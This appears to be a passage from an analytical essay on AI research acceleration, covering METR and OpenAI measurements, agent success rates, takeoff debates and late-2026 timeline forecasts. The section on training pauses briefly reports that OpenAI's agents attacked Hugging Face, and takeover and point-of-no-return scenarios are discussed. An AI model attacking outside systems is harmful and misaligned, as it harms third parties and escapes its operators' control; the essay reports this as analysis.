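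Tadepalli's argument is compatible with METR's finding about computing, because METR was referring to computing for training and Tadepalli to computing for experiments. How to divide the credit is partly a matter of definition. In the same example, the extra chips alone would have raised the pace by 37%, and the remaining 17 percentage points of the increase require both the chips and AI. If the company bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole increase. But the distinction matters for the feedback loop, because a speed-up that depends on buying more chips each year will weaken when the purchases slow down, however good the AI researchers become.

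nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic each show a single speed-up of about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with the first. The second may just be the same large-scale training of reasoning models, which Anthropic took up later.

If a new training method caused the speed-up, progress should follow a steeper straight line after the bend, whereas AI labour should keep raising the pace as the models improve. nostalgebraist thinks the data since the bend look roughly straight, but a year of results from a few models can't rule out a gradual curve. METR partly agrees, saying that causes other than AI labour probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Reasoning training probably started the speed-up, and AI labour probably now accounts for a substantial but poorly measured part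 of it.

Even if METR's 80% figure is right, it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the loop was still too weak to do so, though apparently getting stronger.

### What AI agents do inside the laboratories

Another measure is the share of AI research that AI itself leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to classify the work by who led it, and the figures would be too high if those models overrated Claude's contributions.

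The figure is also a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nobody had any other help from AI, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. A twofold speed-up would have to come mostly from Claude assisting with work that people lead, which is also how Anthropic's staff described the speed-up to METR.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, reports how often agents finished research tasks without help. The last two rows below come from applying METR's formula to these figures, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths.

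| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the length of task that agents complete 50% of the time doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's time horizons grew, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly changed. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but did not become reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than any in these data.

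In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam focuses on the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. In September he had interpreted OpenAI's earlier figures as showing no progress on real research tasks. He sees progress in the November figures, but far less than forecasts implied. He puts the task length at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after correcting for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's tests would suggest about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure.

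Part of that gap comes from whose working speed is used to measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, but as Naam acknowledges, an expert who already knows the work may be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes METR's testers nine hours might count as less than one hour inside OpenAI. That would leave a gap of a little over threefold, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. Naam's comparison is good evidence that test results overstate what agents can do reliably, but it doesn't show that progress is slow, because in the same data, the length of task that agents complete 50% of the time is growing quickly.

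Success also varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Task at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents as the models improved. These figures understate the agents' progress if researchers began delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suit agents.

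People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

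### More activity than output

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure research inputs, and agents can do a lot of work without producing useful results.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By Tadepalli's equation, losing that much labour would slow progress by about 24%, and losing that much computing power would slow it by 15%. Agents that exactly offset either loss would therefore make progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as it would be without them. The questions were hypothetical and the staff may have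 assumed they could keep older tools, but the answers suggest a much smaller effect than the growth in usage does.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks. It still concludes that agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

The wider software industry shows a similar gap. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Code still has to be reviewed and tested, and someone has to decide what is worth building. Commercial software isn't AI research, but the study shows that a large rise in coding activity can lead to a much smaller rise in finished products.

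Independent evidence on whole research projects is scarce. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

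Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and both models are older than those behind the October figures. The authors had also already answered the questions themselves, which may have made them less receptive to another approach. But the result agrees with METR's tests and OpenAI's interviews, in which agents were much better at carrying out research than at deciding what was worth doing.

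### Training pauses

Interruptions to training make the latest measurements harder to interpret. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In late September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. OpenAI's researchers also moved towards safety work, and documented working time on safety rose 77% between January and September.

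A four-week halt sets a company that gains 16 index points a year back by only about 1.2 points. But it lowers the measured pace for a single quarter by almost a third, and if the delayed results then arrive together, the next quarter can look like an acceleration. Release dates also distort the measured pace. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. A chart of released models would show a gap and then a larger step, even if the company's internal models had been improving steadily.

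## What forecasters infer from the history

Forecasters draw very different conclusions about AI from the same history, largely because they compare it with different cases. A forecaster who compares AI with computer chips will expect long, steady improvement, one who compares it with the Chicago pile will worry about a threshold that test scores don't show, and one who compares it with airspeed records will expect a plateau.

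### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known version of this disagreement is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky. Christiano set out his view in a 2018 essay, and the two argued about it at length in 2021.

Christiano argues that if something would obviously be very valuable, many people will work on it, and that in fields with a lot of money and researchers, most progress is gradual by most measures. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a large field, people notice it and invest in it well before it takes the lead, so forecasters can see it catching up. He likewise expects that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have enormous effects. He accepts that people had excellent reasons to expect a jump from nuclear weapons, but thinks nobody has given comparable reasons for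 AI.

Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors, but doubts that their effects will be proportionate. An hour before the Chicago pile could sustain a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but had no practical use. His main example is again human evolution, since chimpanzees have nearly the same brain machinery as humans but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. He also expects regulation to limit the economic effects of moderately capable AI, since designing a vaccine faster changes little when approval takes most of the time. He therefore thinks the economy might grow about 5% a year until an AI system becomes capable enough to kill everyone.

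Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build power stations, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful. Technologies often jump in features that nobody is working on. AI Impacts' search supports him, because the few trends in how well a product did its main job had no large jumps. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still shows what is possible. Fairly few genetic changes gave apes abilities in many fields at once, and AI developers might come across a similar change.

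Christiano's rule depends on how broadly one defines a field. The Wrights' success in 1903 falls outside the rule if the field is powered aircraft, which few people were working on, but breaks it if the field includes balloons and airships, which many had worked on. AI test scores up to 2026 fit Christiano's view better, since they show changes of pace rather than large jumps. But smooth scores can't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is about effects on the world.

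### World output as a yardstick

Christiano proposed a test to distinguish the two views. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow takeoff" would be faster than anything in economic history. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, about five times the average between 2000 and 2019. In 2021 he put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30%, and the chance of something as abrupt as Yudkowsky's scenario at 10–20%.

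Christiano had meant to choose a pattern with no historical precedent. Another participant pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents in one series of world output, around the beginnings of farming, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano conceded the point but suspected that better data would smooth out those jumps, which is reasonable given how little anyone knows about output at that time.

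The chance of passing the test depends on which growth law one takes from history. If the growth rate rises as output to the power B, as in Roodman's model, the four-year doubling comes first whenever B is 2 or less. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55, it would finish more than eight years before the formula reaches infinity, and the first one-year doubling would start about three years before. Smooth hyperbolic growth of this kind therefore counts as a slow takeoff, even though it ends in an explosion. Hanson's sequence of eras could easily fail the test, because his next era might begin with almost no warning.

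Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, objects to using world output as a measure at all. He cares about the point after which people can no longer do much to prevent an AI catastrophe, and he thinks it could come years before growth picks up. Raising world output means building factories and robots and getting businesses to use them. Gaining political or military control might take less time and need only a few very expensive AI systems. He cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output took off only later.

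The colonial example shows that power can shift without a boom in output, though those conquests took centuries and were obvious to the people living through them. Kokotajlo's alternative, the point of no return, is also hard to use because people may recognise it only afterwards, if at all, whereas forecasters can at least check output.

Christiano's recent statements make the objection more pressing. He is now on OpenAI's board but, speaking for himself, told Mother Jones in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that he sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. World output can't double in six months at anything like current growth rates, so his own test would give no warning. According to the article, most people who worry about such risks still think they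 are more likely a few years away.

### Davidson's three-year takeoff

In Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, progress is continuous but fast. The model estimates that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that it will be well beyond human ability within another year. These estimates cover what AI could do in principle, and companies could take longer to put the systems to work.

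Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, the amount of computing used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. His central guess is that an AI that can do every job needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that can do 20% of them, but he allows for anything from ten times to a billion times. Two feedback loops speed up progress between those levels. Impressive AI attracts investors, who pay for larger training runs, and AI takes over more of the research on software and chips.

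A worked example shows how strong the research loop could be. Suppose 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 years of one person's work. By the time AI can do this research, a doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But a company with enough computing to train such a system could also run about 100 million copies of it. If they never got in each other's way, they would finish in about two weeks. (The original rounds this up to a month.)

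The model limits this speed-up with a standard formula from economics:

output = [a·X^ρ + (1−a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is the work AI does, Z is everything it can't do, a is the weight on AI's part, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is −1, the formula is Amdahl's law. Davidson uses −0.5, which makes replacement easier. If X and Z start out equal and a is 0.5, unlimited AI work multiplies output by at most 4 with Davidson's value and 2 under Amdahl's law. If a is 0.9, those limits rise to 100 and 10.

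A good part of the short takeoff comes from the assumed size of the gap. Davidson expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while, mostly because of rising investment. At that pace, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross even if AI never helps with research. Investment can't keep rising that fast forever, so the feedback loops matter more than this calculation implies, but a billionfold gap would still mean a much longer takeoff.

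Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found that most changes to the model's inputs moved the dates without removing the explosion, although a preset labelled "conservative" did. He describes every number in the model as an educated guess at best. Some already look wrong, including Davidson's guess that investors would fully recognize AI's importance in about 2034.

### A century of progress in a decade

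Davidson's model is about AI itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider technology in general and argue that AI could drive a century of progress in less than ten years. If a century of events were compressed into ten years, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how fast the combined research effort of all AI systems is growing. Training runs get about 4.5 times larger each year and algorithms about three times more efficient, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold. They assume that developers use all of this gain to reduce the computing each copy of an AI needs, so the same chips can run ten times as many copies. The computing available for running AI also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of copies can grow 25-fold. The number of human researchers grows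 by at most 4% a year.

Next, they suppose that AI's research effort catches up with that of all human researchers, which they think is likely within two decades. In their conservative scenario, training runs then stop growing, the other trends slow down, and AI software research doesn't accelerate itself. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the following decade.

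The last step uses the idea production function for the whole economy, with λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4. A research workforce growing 4% a year then raises productivity by 1.25% a year. Because λ is below 1, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold for progress to go ten times as fast (21.5^0.75 ≈ 10). It then has to grow 40% a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which is another 29-fold increase over ten years. The total increase is about 620-fold. A ten-million-fold increase is far larger, and by their calculation it would produce over 300 years' worth of progress in the decade.

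With these values, the returns to research, r, are only about 0.31, far too low for technology in general to sustain its own acceleration. The speed-up comes from the assumed supply of AI researchers. The argument therefore depends less on a software explosion, which MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds, but it does require AI that can do almost all the thinking human researchers do.

The growth rate of 25-fold a year is probably too high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says in a footnote that halving the cost of running a language model takes about four times the effective training compute. Tenfold growth in that compute would then cut the cost of running AI only about threefold, and the number of copies would grow about eightfold a year, though the argument would still hold with much slower growth.

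A more serious problem is that millions of extra researchers may not help much if they have to wait for the same experiments. In another footnote, the paper considers an equation in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress 13 times as fast by the end of the decade, even if ideas never get harder to find. If effort grew at a steady rate, progress would average about seven times the old pace, so the decade would bring about 70 years of progress, short of a century. The paper concedes that its case is no longer clear under this equation.

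MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design far better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. They add that average progress across fields could still amount to a century's worth even if medicine or particle physics stopped advancing altogether, provided mathematics and computing advanced fast enough. But their equation describes productivity across the economy, and a century's worth of new mathematics would barely affect productivity until someone found a use for it.

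### Forecasts of a plateau

Other forecasters expect AI to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve reaches its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. Under this fit, horizons would never exceed twice their level on that date.

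According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released was already well above the curve. METR's later figures support this. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, and by the following spring Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon more than four times as long as GPT-5's.

The fitting method probably contributed to the error. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a 20% miss on a two-hour horizon counted 3,600 times as much as a 20% miss on a two-minute one. The curve therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives both misses the same weight.

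Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which multiplies a system's basic ability by a factor for reasoning to get its horizon. Each follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting, so in this model continued growth requires another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the early failure of the simple curve isn't evidence against it. By July, the best models had passed the range that METR could measure reliably, which makes the second model hard to test.

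Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, though they regarded further exponential growth as plausible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also supports the claim that such forecasts are fragile. It reports that four reasonable models fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

Alexander concludes that nobody can predict when a trend will plateau from the curve alone. Someone who understands what drives the trend should use that knowledge, such as by estimating how many more data centres companies can build. For a trend that nobody understands, he suggests Lindy's law, under which a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t+s) chance of lasting another s years. If the current trend in AI began in 2019, it has a 22% chance of ending within two years under this law.

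This answer depends on the starting date. Counting from April 2024, when Epoch's index sped up, the chance of a change within two years is about 43%. The rule also does not predict whether that change would be another acceleration or a plateau.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, forecast a slowdown by adding up several S-curves, one for each wave of AI research since the 1950s. They estimate that the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. But they fitted the curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems and checked the result against the number of AI papers, and neither count measures what AI can do. Their data also stop in 2023, so the supposed peak in growth lies just beyond the last point, where a small change in the data could move it by years. Epoch's index, which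 does measure ability, began rising faster in 2024.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. For most of 2026, its members' own forecasts were later. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder if it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

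In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a simpler method in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtract 1 from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the factor was 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. On those estimates, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the automated coder at about May 2028. If the starting factor was only 1.04, roughly the lowest he considers plausible, the date moves to spring 2030. The date depends much more on whether the doublings continue than on the starting factor.

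Methods based on revenue and on METR's time horizons gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have leaned towards the answers they already believed.

In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

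The reason was METR's report on Anthropic, whose central estimates imply that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues judged this to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found measured progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

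This is a large change to base on one heavily redacted report. METR's range for the overall speed-up would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4, and Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share would put it below about 1.4. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and warns that some people are overreacting. Naam thinks the gap between such forecasts and what agents can do on real research tasks is widening.

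The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, gets much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table also includes two questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as they stood in July 2026.

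| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI preferable to all human AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | – | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | – | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
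| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | The same | 2050 |

Some of the 23 years between the first and last rows come from different definitions. An AI system could replace every researcher at an AI company and still be worse than a good lawyer or manager. The two Metaculus questions give a rough estimate of the effect of definitions, because similar numbers of people answered both. The harder question requires a system to pass robotics tests and a two-hour interrogation by people trying to expose it as a machine, and its forecast date is about four years later. Davidson's estimate of three years from 20% of jobs to all of them is similar. On these figures, definitions account for three or four years of the gap, and different conditions and expectations about the pace of progress account for about 19.

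No published forecast shows how much of those 19 years comes from assumed acceleration, but acceleration probably matters more for the later milestones than for the first. Kokotajlo's August calculation put an automated coder in 2028 even with a constant doubling time. Acceleration also affects how much the definitions matter. If AI research speeds itself up, AI might go from replacing AI researchers to outperforming people in every other profession in a few years. If it doesn't, that step could take decades, and two people who agreed about 2027 could still disagree about 2050.

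The dates also differ because the forecasts rest on different conditions. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does arrive by then, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The AI Futures Project's date assumes no serious slowdown, although OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. The expert survey took place in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
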